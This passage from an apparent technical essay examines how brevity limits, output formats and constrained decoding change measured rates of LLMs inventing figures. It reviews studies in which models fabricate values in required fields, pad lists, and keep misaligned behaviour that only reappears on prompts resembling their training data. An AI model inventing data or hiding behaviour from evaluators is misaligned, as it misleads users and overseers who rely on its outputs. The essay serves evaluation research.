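An answer that loses its figure becomes an abstention, and one that loses its disclaimer becomes a bare fabrication, but both changes reduce the count of figures after disclaimers by one. Suppose that, of the 60 answers in the example, 15 lose the figure, 35 lose the disclaimer and 10 keep both. If the other 140 answers still contain no invented figures, the rate of fabrication after a disclaimer falls from 30% to 5%. But the model still invents 45 revenues, 35 of them now without a disclaimer, so the overall rate of invented figures falls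 only from 30% to 22.5%. To notice this, the evaluator also has to count bare fabrications.

The best-known evidence suggests that brevity instructions can encourage fabrication. For *Phare*, a benchmark from the testing company Giskard, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions drawn largely from satirical articles. In one example, the question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National won the elections, and a model described a secret agreement with Italy. Some prompts had neutral instructions or none, while others had instructions to answer concisely or "in a few words". Eleven of the 17 models were significantly worse at resisting the misinformation when told to be brief. The largest drop was 20%, though it's unclear from the paper whether this means percentage points.

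Each question in the misinformation test seems to have had only one type of prompt. The test contained 876 questions, and for most models the results comprise 446 answers to concise prompts and 430 to neutral ones, which also add up to 876. If the harder questions happened to fall in the concise group, every model would have done a little worse there. With groups of this size, chance could easily produce a gap of a few points but not one of 20, so the largest effects are probably real. Asking every question with both types of prompt would show whether the smaller effects are real too.

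In a blog post about the results, *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Dora (2025) attributes the effect to the length of a good rebuttal. A model that has to be brief must either give a short, false answer or reject the question and seem unhelpful. Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because the judges were told to accept a response in which the model said it wasn't aware of the event, which takes only a few words. A more likely reason is that "in a few words" leads the model to treat the question as one with a short factual answer, such as the name of a country. If so, a brevity instruction on the revenue question could well remove the disclaimer and leave the figure.

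The models in this test are now old. Concise instructions affected GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among others, but made no significant difference for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) announced a second round that included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. None of the newest flagship models was significantly more factual than its predecessor from 18 months earlier. The announcement gives no new results for concise instructions, so it doesn't show whether newer models are still sensitive to them.

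### Evidence that shorter answers are better

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) asked models for shorter answers to 115 problems on which small models had done better than large ones. For mathematics, for example, the limit was under 50 words. The large models' median response fell from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose by 26.3 points. The small models' accuracy fell by 3.1 points. Hakim's explanation is that large models often get answers wrong because they elaborate too much.

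The size of the gain is hard to interpret because Hakim chose problems on which the large models had done badly, which left plenty of room for improvement. Any change to the prompt might have produced some of the gain, so a reworded prompt that didn't mention length would have been a useful comparison. The problems also all had correct answers that the models could often reach, whereas a model that has no basis for a company's revenue can't recall the figure by giving a shorter answer.

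A summarisation test is closer to the problem of invented figures, because it measures whether a model adds things that aren't in the source. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, had six models summarise 100 Arabic texts, and five models judged each summary. They then repeated the test with a 50-word limit, which was presumably an instruction to the model, since output caps count tokens. On average, the judges marked a summary inaccurate 7.20% of the time without the limit and 5.04% with it. Alotaibi and colleagues present this as a 30% improvement that needs no retraining.

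One of the six models, Jais-70B, wrote no summaries in the second condition. This makes little difference, because the average for the other five without a limit was 7.28%. A breakdown by judge for those five models reveals a bigger problem:

| Judge | No limit | 50-word limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 13.4% | 2.2% |
| ALLaM | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.8% | 1.0% |
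| Jais-70B | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| All five judges | 7.28% | 5.04% |

The whole improvement comes from Llama-70B's judgements. The other four judges together marked summaries as inaccurate 115 times out of 2,000 in each condition. Llama-70B may have caught real errors in the longer summaries that the others missed, or it may judge long summaries more harshly. A person could find out by checking the summaries that only Llama-70B marked down. Alotaibi and colleagues report that the overall difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0013), but their test treats the five judgements of each summary as independent.

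The study concedes that a shorter summary offers fewer chances for error, but argues that this can't be the only cause because Jais-70B became less faithful under the 50-word limit, with its rate rising from 15.67% to 18.2%. However, those figures measure how often Jais-70B marked summaries down as a judge. When it wrote summaries, its rate was 6.8% without the limit, and it was never tested with the limit. The study is therefore weak evidence that a 50-word limit makes models more faithful, and it didn't count disclaimers.

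### Errors per answer and errors per claim

A long answer makes more claims than a short one, so it is more likely to contain at least one error even if each claim is just as reliable. If a share e of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, measured how e changes with length. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and set the length with an instruction. Wikipedia or a web search supported 94.5% of the claims in the 100-word biographies, 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at about 500. In a second task, GPT-4o described things other than people, and the share fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

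These small differences per claim become large when measured per answer. Suppose a 100-word biography makes 12 claims and a 500-word one makes 60. With error rates of 5.5% and 9.5%, the chance of at least one error is about 49% for the short biography and over 99% for the long one. At a 5.5% error rate, the long biography would still have a 97% chance. Most of the increase comes from the number of claims, so a developer could halve the share of answers containing an error by asking for less text.

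Zhao and colleagues also investigated why later claims are less accurate. To test whether early errors lead to later ones, they changed a fact in the first sentence, such as a date of birth, and let the model continue. The later sentences were about as accurate as before, at 91.2% compared with 90.8%. A longer preceding text made no difference either. But accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several. They conclude that a model uses its most reliable facts first and is then left with less certain ones.

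This is a good reason to expect fewer errors in short biographies, but it may not apply to the revenue question. There the user wants one particular fact that the model doesn't have, so the model can't put a more reliable fact first. A brevity instruction might still remove extra figures. If the model had written "$4.2 million, up 12% on 2018, with 35 employees", a shorter answer could leave out the growth rate and the headcount. The number of invented figures would fall from three to one, but the share of answers with an invented revenue would stay the same.

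### Length as a confounder

Length can also mislead an evaluator who compares answers without limiting their length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers to short factual questions tended to be longer than right ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average length of ten sampled answers was enough to separate right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.72. Semantic entropy, a much more elaborate method of detecting hallucinations that measures how much several answers differ in meaning, reached 0.77. For a Mistral model, the scores were 0.71 and 0.73.

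Part of this link may come from the labels, because the researchers counted refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal such as "I don't have access to this company's accounts" is much longer than a correct answer like "Paris". An evaluator who used length to detect invented content could therefore flag refusals. The study also found that the models often ignored instructions to be brief, so anyone testing one should first check that the answers became shorter.

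Shorter answers can also reflect a real improvement. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used reinforcement learning to reduce unsupported claims in biographies. The average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. If the model had dropped claims at random, only about 4 correct ones would have remained. Cutting off the end of each biography might have preserved a few more, since earlier claims tend to be more accurate, but probably not nearly all of them. The model shortened its answers by leaving out mostly unsupported claims, so adjusting the results for length would have removed some of the real improvement.

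## How answer-format rules change the observed rate

An answer-format rule can determine which part of the revenue answer the model drops, whereas a brevity instruction leaves that open. For example, "reply with a number only" excludes a disclaimer.

### Which answers each format allows

Developers who want a program to read the answers often ask for JSON, a text format of named fields and values. A schema lists the fields and the kinds of value each accepts. For the revenue question, it might contain a single field, "revenue_2019_usd", that accepts only a number. A developer can also allow an escape value, such as null or "insufficient evidence", which lets the model abstain without breaking the format.

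| Format | Can the model abstain? | Can it disclaim, then give a figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | Yes | Yes |
| Number only | No | No |
| Multiple choice between four amounts | No | No |
| The same, with "unknown" as a fifth choice | Yes | No |
| JSON with a required number | No | No |
| JSON with a number or null | Yes | No |
| JSON with a text field for notes, then a required number | No | Yes |

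The table assumes that the model follows the format. If the format is only a request in the prompt, the model can ignore it and write "I don't know". Constrained decoding takes away that possibility. As Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a page of developer documentation, explains, the software compiles the schema into a grammar that limits what the model can output. At each step, the software gives every forbidden token a probability of zero and scales up the others. If the model had given the permitted tokens a total probability of Z, a permitted token t now has probability

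p(t) / Z

Suppose a grammar requires the answer to the revenue question to be either a number or the word "unknown". Without the grammar, the model would give 90% of its probability to "I" (the start of the disclaimer), 6% to digits and 4% to "unknown". The grammar forbids "I", so Z, the total probability of the allowed options, is 0.10. Dividing by Z raises the probability of digits to 60% and of "unknown" to 40%. The model now gives a figure more often than not, even though the format lets it abstain. If the format allowed only a number, the probability of a figure would be 100%.

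Safety refusals and answers that hit the token limit can still break the schema, according to both Anthropic and OpenAI's *Structured outputs*. Neither company lists missing information as an exception, so the developer has to provide for it. OpenAI's system makes every field required, though a developer can let a field accept null. OpenAI's guide warns that the model "will always try to adhere to the provided schema", which can cause hallucinations when the input has nothing to do with the schema.

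An answer in the right format can still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models source texts and asked for JSON. GPT-5.4's output followed the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values exactly matched the correct ones, even though the source contained the answers. But the scoring is strict, so "United States" would count as wrong where the correct value is "American".

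### The same question in three formats

The most direct test of answer formats is *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), which asked 13 models the same question about the same input and changed only the format of the answer. The inputs were 40 social-media posts on topics such as health and urban policy, each with engagement counts (for example, 12,400 likes and 870 replies) but no reply text. The models had to describe how people were reacting. Since they had no replies to read, any specific claim about what people were saying or feeling counted as invented.

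Usman tested three answer formats. One was two to four sentences of prose. Another was JSON in which every field had an escape value. The last was JSON without escape values, in which the model had to choose a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and quote a representative reaction. A program scored the JSON by checking whether the fields contained anything other than escape values. A language model judged the prose and agreed with a second judge 93% of the time.

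Each percentage below comes from 40 trials per model, except for Claude Opus 4.8, which had 53 in each JSON format. Three open-weight models share a row because their results were identical.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape value | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
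| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 prose answers, in none of the answers with an escape value, and in all 40 answers with required fields. In one case it called opinion "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. The difference between prose and required fields is so large that the small number of trials hardly matters. The 95% confidence interval has an upper limit of 13% for prose and a lower limit of 91% for required fields.

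The nine open-weight models provide much weaker evidence that the format causes invention. On average, they invented a reaction in 91% of prose answers, 94% of answers with an escape value and 100% of answers with required fields. Most of them would have invented something in any format, so the required fields substantially raised the rate for only a few, chiefly Gemma 4 e4B, which went from 65% to 100%.

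Usman also included controls. When the posts came with three real replies that all leaned the same way, the judge found no invented reactions in the prose. In a second test, on customer-support tickets, the four commercial models filled in every required field correctly in 20 of 20 trials when they had a transcript of the customer's call. A general tendency to refuse to fill in forms therefore doesn't explain the refusals below.

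*PhantomFill* measures behaviour similar to that in the revenue answer, but not identical. Its prose scores don't distinguish invented reactions that follow a disclaimer from those that don't, and the inventions are mostly moods and themes, not figures. The study has a single author, uses synthetic inputs and tests models that are no longer current. OpenAI's guide now recommends GPT-5.6 for new projects, and Anthropic's page lists Claude Opus 5.5. No published study appears to have repeated the test on newer commercial models.

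### Models that broke the format

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0% on the required fields because it never filled them in. In all 40 trials, it wrote an explanation of why it couldn't do so honestly. Opus 4.8 did the same in 39 of 53 trials. Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model than Haiku, filled in the form with invented content 90% of the time. Usman concludes that whether a model resists filling in a form depends on its training, not its size. Three models from one company can't establish that, but they do show that a more capable model can invent content more often than a less capable one.

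A program that expects JSON treats a prose refusal as a failure, and an evaluator might likewise drop it from the results. Opus returned JSON in 14 of its 53 trials and invented a reaction in about 7 of those. If the evaluator counted only JSON answers, Opus's rate of invented reactions would rise from 13% to about 50%. Haiku returned no JSON, so its rate could not be calculated.

The Claude models could refuse in this way because they received the schema only in the prompt. Under constrained decoding, Haiku couldn't have written its explanation unless the system treated it as a safety refusal. Usman tested constrained decoding only on open-weight models, so we don't know what Haiku would have put in the fields.

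### When models use an escape value

Gemma 4 26B invented a reaction in only 60% of trials when it had an escape value, so Usman's statement that all nine open-weight models ignored the escape value is slightly too strong. The result is clearer under constrained decoding. Five of the open models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, each had 40 trials with a grammar that allowed "insufficient evidence" or null in the relevant fields. None of them used either option for the sentiment, the themes or the quoted reaction, though they did so 12 times for a fourth field, on how controversial the post was.

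Usman takes this as a sign that the models detect the option but avoid using it when that would mean giving no answer. The evidence is thin because nine of the 12 cases come from one model, Qwen2.5 7B. Another possible explanation is that controversy is harder to guess than sentiment.

Larger open models seem to use an escape value more often. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked eight open-weight models, with up to 32 billion weights, to list items from 558 real documents, such as the requests in an email or the drugs in a case report. Of these documents, 105 had nothing to list, and the table shows how often the models listed something anyway.

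| Format | Lists with at least one entry |
|---|---|
| No minimum length | 34.9% |
| Minimum of one, in the prompt only | 42.3% |
| Minimum of one, with constrained decoding | 82.4% |
| The same, with "N/A" allowed | 30.0% |

Here, allowing the escape value "N/A" removed the whole effect of the required entry. It helped less when the schema required three or five entries and the document had fewer. Models then listed too many items 90.1% of the time without the option and 51.0% with it. The two smallest models, Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, hardly used "N/A" and still padded 89.6% and 83.0% of their lists. This agrees with Usman's test of the same two models, in which neither ever used the escape value. Barali and Paudel's prompt also told the models to use "N/A" when information was missing, and that instruction may have helped as much as the option itself.

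In one email with a single request, Qwen3.5-9B also listed the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan", as a request. With an enforced minimum number of entries, about 80% of the extra entries were text from the document mislabeled like this. A question about a company's revenue gives the model nothing similar to copy, so it would have to invent a figure.

Two of Barali and Paudel's smaller experiments matter for anyone who evaluates a finished product. Some software automatically returns a list that is too short to the model with an error message. After one such retry, the share of these lists padded with too many items rose from 10.0% to 69.0% for Qwen3.5-9B. An evaluator who sees only the final output would miss the model's more accurate first answer. Letting the same model reason before answering also raised the share of padded lists, from 43–47% to 81–83%. A phrase search found that the reasoning had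 mentioned the shortage in nearly nine out of ten padded cases. This resembles an invented figure after a disclaimer, but the disclaimer is in the reasoning, so a grader who reads only the JSON won't see it.

Constrained decoding can also make a model abstain less when abstention is a permitted answer. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested three small Qwen3 models on choosing a software tool for a user's request. In 200 cases, none of the ten tools offered was suitable, so the right answer was "None". Lee compared free answers of up to 256 tokens, answers that stopped after the first line, and one-line answers that a grammar limited to the ten tool names and "None". This design separates the effect of the grammar from the effect of a shorter answer.

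| Change in correct abstentions (points) | From stopping after one line | From the grammar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, English | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Korean | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, English | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 |

The English results fit the arithmetic of blocked tokens in the revenue example. In Korean, two large effects cancel out, so the smallest model seems unaffected overall. The grammar's gain there came mostly from making answers readable. Across all the models and both languages, the grammar turned 698 wrong answers into correct abstentions, and 545 of those had previously contained no readable answer. An evaluator who introduces a strict format and a short answer together could easily mistake a result like the Korean one for no effect.

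### An instruction against a required field

Developers often try to prevent invention by telling the model not to do it. Usman told the models not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the prose task, this instruction cut the invention rate from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it helped only Phi-4 among the five models that needed it. Phi-4's rate fell from 100% to 0% because it put null in every field. The instruction made no difference to GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or the two Gemma models, and Opus 4.8 resisted invention with or without it.

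Usman ran only ten trials per model in this test. Even if a model invented a figure in all ten, its true rate could be as low as 72%, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. The test also gave the models two conflicting demands, because the schema had no value for missing data. It measured which demand they followed, but not whether instructions work when the schema allows a model to report that data is missing.

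Other results suggest that they often do. *PEN-STACK* (2026), a study of AI agents that plan changes to genomes, asked models for six quantities that only specialised software could compute, such as a safety score or the number of unintended cuts, so any specific value a model gave without that software was invented. It is the closest of these studies to the revenue question because the answers are numbers.

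| Model | Invented values by default | Invented values when coached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 237 of 240 | 0 of 240 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super-120B | 240 of 240 | 0 of 240 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 233 of 240 | 5 of 240 |

The coaching may have worked because it let the models omit a value, which Usman's required schema did not allow. By default, Haiku 4.5 invented almost every number here, although it never filled in Usman's form. A low rate on one kind of question is therefore poor evidence of a low rate on another, even for the same model.

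Barali and Paudel found an instruction that helped without an escape value. They kept the minimum number of items in the prompt's schema but told the model to list all the available items if the document contained fewer. The share of lists with too many items fell from 55.4% to about 31%, slightly below the rate with no minimum. However, the models also left out 24.3% of the real items, compared with 17.0% when there was no minimum.

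### A disclaimer and an invention in one object

Usman's support tickets show what can happen when a form has room for a disclaimer in one field but not in another. Each ticket included details such as its priority and the number of earlier contacts, but in place of the customer's words it had only a note that nobody had transcribed the call. GPT-5.5 invented nothing in prose and nothing when every field had an escape value. With required fields, its results depended on the field:

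| Field | What it accepts | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| Customer sentiment | One value from a fixed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | A list with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | Any text | 0 of 20 |

The model wrote text such as "no quote available" in the quote field, and in the same JSON object it gave the customer's sentiment as "frustrated". Someone reading the whole object would see that the sentiment was not based on anything the customer had said, but a dashboard showing only the sentiment would present the invented value as data.

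Usman's explanation is that models invent answers when a field has no room for a hedge. A disclaimer fits in a text field but not in a fixed list of sentiments. This explains the results for the sentiment and the quote well, but those for the list of complaints less well. Usman counts lists with a minimum length among the fields that have no room for a hedge, yet GPT-5.5 invented complaints in only three of 20 trials. If the entries in such a list are free text, one of them can be a disclaimer.

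The fields also require very different kinds of answers. Making up a customer's exact words is clearly invention, whereas "frustrated" is a reasonable guess about a customer who has already made contact three times about a high-priority problem. Some evaluators would call that an estimate, like a revenue range based on headcount. A better test would make the sentiment a text field and keep everything else the same. If GPT-5.5 then wrote "unknown", the fixed list would be the cause, but if it still wrote "frustrated", the cause would be the kind of question.

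The score for such an object depends on how the evaluator adds up the fields. By object, GPT-5.5's rate is 100%, because all 20 contain an invention. By field, it is 38% (23 of 60). Other rules would give a higher number. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) classifies a field as present, null or missing, and counts a hallucination if the model supplies a value where the correct entry is null. Read literally, this rule counts "no quote available" as a hallucination, although it is the only honest entry the field allowed.

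Whether the object contains an invention after a disclaimer depends on the order of its fields and on what the disclaimer covers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems generate required fields in schema order. If the sentiment comes first, the model invents it before writing that no quote is available, so the object resembles the revenue answer with a late warning. If the quote comes first, the disclaimer precedes the invention, but "no quote available" covers only the quote. A disclaimer such as "the call has no transcript" would arguably cover the sentiment too.

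An evaluator can test a model on the revenue question with two versions of a JSON schema, one with a text field about the available sources before the revenue field and one with it after. If the model writes "I don't have access to the accounts" in the first field and 4200000 in the next, it has still invented a figure after a disclaimer. If null is allowed and the model chooses it more often when the sources field comes first, then writing the disclaimer first affects whether the model gives a figure.

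### When the format creates abstention

Models that are given an option to abstain can also use it on questions they could have answered. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 logic problems, each with a definite answer, and asked whether a conclusion was true or false. The revised version of the study tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points.

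The researchers then took the problems on which the models had abstained and asked them again without the third option. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% they would have got by guessing. Ling and colleagues conclude that the option makes models abstain on questions they can answer. That is true of some of the questions, but fewer than 66% suggests. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

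k + (1 − k)/2

An accuracy of 66% gives k = 32%, so the models could solve about a third of the problems they had abstained on. They may have had good reason to abstain on the others.

When Ling and colleagues replaced the "Unknown" option with a random word, such as "Cerulean" or "Triangular", the models chose it almost as often. The researchers take this as evidence that models imitate the form of abstention without being uncertain. But in one of their examples, the model wrote that it couldn't determine the answer and would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". It seems to have been uncertain and to have used the only option it had to express that.

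The effect was also mostly confined to the true-or-false problems. On four-option questions about science, medicine and general knowledge, the models chose "Unknown" in at most 2.5% of cases. On the logic problems, they chose it more often when the proof needed more steps. "Unknown" in such problems means that the premises don't settle the matter, so a model that can't find a proof might reasonably choose it. The revenue question is closer to the knowledge questions in this respect. An escape value might therefore cause little needless abstention when the user has pasted in the company's accounts, although nobody seems to have tested this for figures.

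Fine-tuning can change how readily a model chooses an "Unknown" option. In the Gemma 4 family, the smaller instruction-tuned models chose "Unknown" more often than their pretrained-only versions, but this gap mostly closed in the larger models. A small model might therefore invent fewer figures after fine-tuning because it has become more inclined to choose any option that lets it avoid answering. Questions with known answers would reveal this, since the model would start to abstain on those too.

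### How the rate can fall to zero while inventions increase

Suppose an evaluator asks a fine-tuned model for the revenues of 100 companies that its training data doesn't cover, first letting it answer in prose and then adding the rule "reply with a number only". The counts in this example are invented, but the pattern resembles GPT-5.5's results on Usman's posts.

| | Prose | Number only |
|---|---|---|
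| Disclaimer, then an invented figure | 30 | 0 |
| Invented figure without a disclaimer | 10 | 95 |
| Abstention | 60 | 5 |
| All invented figures | 40 | 95 |

In the five abstentions under the number-only rule, the model broke the rule and wrote something like "I don't know". The rule raises the share of answers with an invented figure from 40% to 95%, while the rate of invented figures after a disclaimer falls from 30% to zero. Reporting only the second rate would make the rule look like a complete success, but the behaviour has been displaced, meaning that it continues in another form. The 30 answers that used to carry a disclaimer no longer do, and at least 55 companies for which the model used to abstain now have an invented revenue.

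The user is worse off because there are more than twice as many invented figures and none of them comes with a warning. A developer who reported only the first row of the table would give a correct number but leave out this harm.

An escape value makes the result better but harder to interpret. Suppose the rule is now "reply with a number or 'unknown'". The model can no longer do both, so each of the 30 answers that combined a disclaimer with a figure has to become one or the other. If the other 70 answers stay as they were, the outcome lies between these two:

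| | All 30 become "unknown" | All 30 become a number |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer, then an invented figure | 0 | 0 |
| Invented figure without a disclaimer | 10 | 40 |
| Abstention | 90 | 60 |

The rate of invented figures after a disclaimer is zero in both columns, but one model invents four times as many revenues as the other. As with brevity instructions, only a count of all invented figures shows this difference. The evaluator also needs 100 matching questions in which the user supplies the accounts. If the model answers "unknown" to 30 of those, some of its 90 abstentions may come from a habit of choosing "unknown" rather than a lack of information.

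## How to tell a removed behaviour from a hidden one

Whether a model with capped answers has stopped inventing revenues depends on what it would write without the cap. Three terms describe the possible outcomes:

- The behaviour is hidden if it is absent under the tested limits but returns when somebody lifts them.
- It is displaced if it has changed form, for example when the disclaimer disappears and the invented figure stays.
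- It is removed if it stays absent across the formats and lengths in which the model could show it, while the model still answers its controls, the matching questions with the information supplied.

One model can fit several of these descriptions, because it may abstain on some questions, drop the disclaimer on others and carry on as before on the rest.

The definition of removal also has to specify which outputs count. Almost any model will make up a revenue figure if a user asks for a short story about a company, and few people would call that a failure. So before testing, the evaluator has to list the formats and lengths that matter, such as plain prose, a full company profile and the product's own JSON form. A claim of removal then covers only the outputs on that list.

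### Three hard cases

Suppose two models both answer the revenue question with "I don't have access to this company's accounts", and a cap ends every answer there. Both score 0% for invented figures. Without the cap, model A invents a revenue figure after the disclaimer in 30% of its answers, while model B always stops at the disclaimer. The behaviour is hidden in A and, if B also passes the other tests, removed in B. The capped answers may be identical, so asking another 10,000 capped questions wouldn't help tell the models apart.

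A product that always enforces the cap is harder to judge. It is safe in one respect, because its users never see a disclaimer followed by an invented revenue. But the behaviour is still hidden rather than removed, because the cap doesn't change the model. It can reappear if someone reuses the weights elsewhere, or raises the cap because customers complain about truncated answers. The cap also needs checking, because if a user can type "go on" after a truncated answer, the model may give the figure in its second message.

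A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never invents a figure in any format. Training has literally removed the inventions, but a program that prints one fixed sentence would do equally well. A developer who claims to have removed the behaviour normally means that the model still answers when it has the information, which is why the definition includes controls.

Real systems fall between these extremes. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested systems that answer questions using passages retrieved from 245 Korean policy reports. Of the 100 questions, 10 had no answer in the reports. A simple system declined all 10 in each of three runs, but it also declined 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable questions. In about half of those cases, it had retrieved at least one passage with relevant evidence. The researchers' own more elaborate system, MARO, never declined a question outright.

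The refusal gap that Shi and colleagues used is about 80 points for the simple system and zero for MARO. A system that refused everything would also have a gap of zero, so an evaluator should report both refusal rates. There is no formula for how many controls a model may decline before it is misleading to call the behaviour "removed", but one in five would be too many for most products.

### Lifting the limit

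The most direct test is to send the same prompts again without the limit. If the figures return, the limit was hiding them. If they don't, that is good evidence against hiding for those prompts, though the model might still invent figures on other prompts or might have started to decline every request. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so a few figures can appear or vanish by chance between runs.

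With a hard cap, the evaluator can avoid this chance variation by having the model continue its cut-off answers instead. This doesn't work for a brevity instruction, because the short answer is already complete. Asking the model to "continue" in a new message is a poor substitute, since the request itself may lead it to add a figure.

Raising the output limit doesn't always help distinguish a removed behaviour from a hidden one. Li and Liu's model that kept repeating one sentence might just have repeated it for longer.

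If the limit is an answer format, lifting it means asking for prose, which can change the results a lot. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark (2026)* tested two Qwen models on questions whose supporting material the researchers had corrupted. In the most heavily corrupted condition, the models scored 57% to 72% when the answer options included an abstention, and 8% to 22% when they had to write their own answer. The researchers attribute this gap to the fact that choosing a ready-made abstention is easier than composing an appropriate refusal. A developer who tested only the multiple-choice version would badly overestimate how often the same model declines in a chat.

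### Separating the effect of training from the effect of format

When a release changes both the model and the format, comparing it with the previous release mixes the two effects. Khoeurn and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their main comparison, which pits complete systems against each other and so can't isolate what MARO's extra components contribute. The solution is to test the old and new models in both the old and new formats, which makes four combinations. If R is the rate of invented figures after a disclaimer, then

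effect of training = R(new model, old format) − R(old model, old format)

effect of format = R(old model, new format) − R(old model, old format)

The effect of training should be measured in the format that gives the behaviour more room to appear, because under a cap that already hides nearly everything, even very successful training can lower the rate by only a few points. Users get the new model in the new format, so its rate there matters for the product, but that rate can't show why the behaviour is rare. If the developer changed several things at once in retraining, the four rates together can't show which change helped.

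### What to count in each answer

The evaluator should count responses with only a disclaimer, only a figure, both, or neither, because displacement shows up only when the disclaimer and figure totals change differently. Khoeurn and colleagues similarly sorted every response into refusals, hedges and answers. On the 10 unanswerable questions, MARO never refused, but it hedged on 7 to 9 of them in each run. A yes-or-no measure of abstention would therefore give MARO 7 to 9 out of 10 if hedges counted as abstentions, and zero if they didn't.

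One hedge resembles the revenue answer. Asked for the 2024 budget of a bus service in the city of Cheongju, MARO first wrote that the material didn't state the figure, then described the subsidies the city paid to other bus services in 2019 and 2020. This is easy to mistake for an invented 2024 budget figure, so the evaluator needs a third label for figures that answer a different question.

Automatic labels also need checking by hand. In one run, the labels from the language model that graded the answers matched human judgements about refusals in only 45 of 80 cases, while those from a fixed set of written rules matched in 67.

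It matters which controls a model stops answering, as well as how many, because declining questions it used to get wrong is an improvement. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports (2026)* checked this for 13 models after adding an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt. In 272 cases, a model then declined an answerable question that it had answered before. The lost answers had scored an average of 0.70 for matching the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.75 for the questions that the models kept answering. That difference was small enough to be chance, and 76% of the lost answers had scored at least 0.5, so the added caution mostly removed usable answers.

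For the revenue question, the evaluator can first give the old model the controls and note which ones it gets right. The evaluator can then count how many of those the new model declines, which measures how many correct answers are lost to its caution.

### Prompts that resemble the original training data

A repaired model may behave well on standard tests but badly on prompts resembling the data that caused the problem. The best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions too. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several proposed remedies in *Conditional misalignment*.

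Researchers tried to remedy the problem by diluting the insecure code with harmless chat. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% when they added a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string, which made the questions look more like the coding examples.

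Another repair was to train the model on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. This brought the rate close to zero on standard questions. With the Python prompt it was about ten times as high, but still only 0.41%, or roughly 10 answers in 2,400, and two of the eight questions accounted for much of it. This repair clearly worked far better than the dilution, but both would have looked almost perfect if tested only on standard questions.

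A repair for invented figures could fail in the same way, though Dubiński and colleagues didn't study them. Li and Liu's models wrote stock amounts after training on examples of financial writing. If a developer then trained such a model on short chats in which it declines to give a revenue figure, it might decline in chats but still write "$4.2 million" when asked for a company profile. The evaluator should therefore include prompts that resemble both the data from which the model learned to invent figures and the repair data.

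New topics matter too. With required fields, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented public reactions in 90% of Usman's trials but never invented a customer's complaint.

Rewording the questions is a weaker test than it may seem. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes answers in which a learned response to the form of a question overrides its content. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. As with the revenue answer, its opening doesn't fit what follows.

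Murray and colleagues took 45 prompts from each of several automated searches for such failures, reworded every prompt 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version. The failure rates were generally still in the tens of percent, only slightly lower than before, so whatever triggered the failures had mostly survived the rewording. A repair that depends on the form of the question could also keep working on reworded prompts, and so look more general than it is. The evaluator needs requests in a different form, such as a table to complete or an email to draft.

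### How deeply the model has learned to abstain

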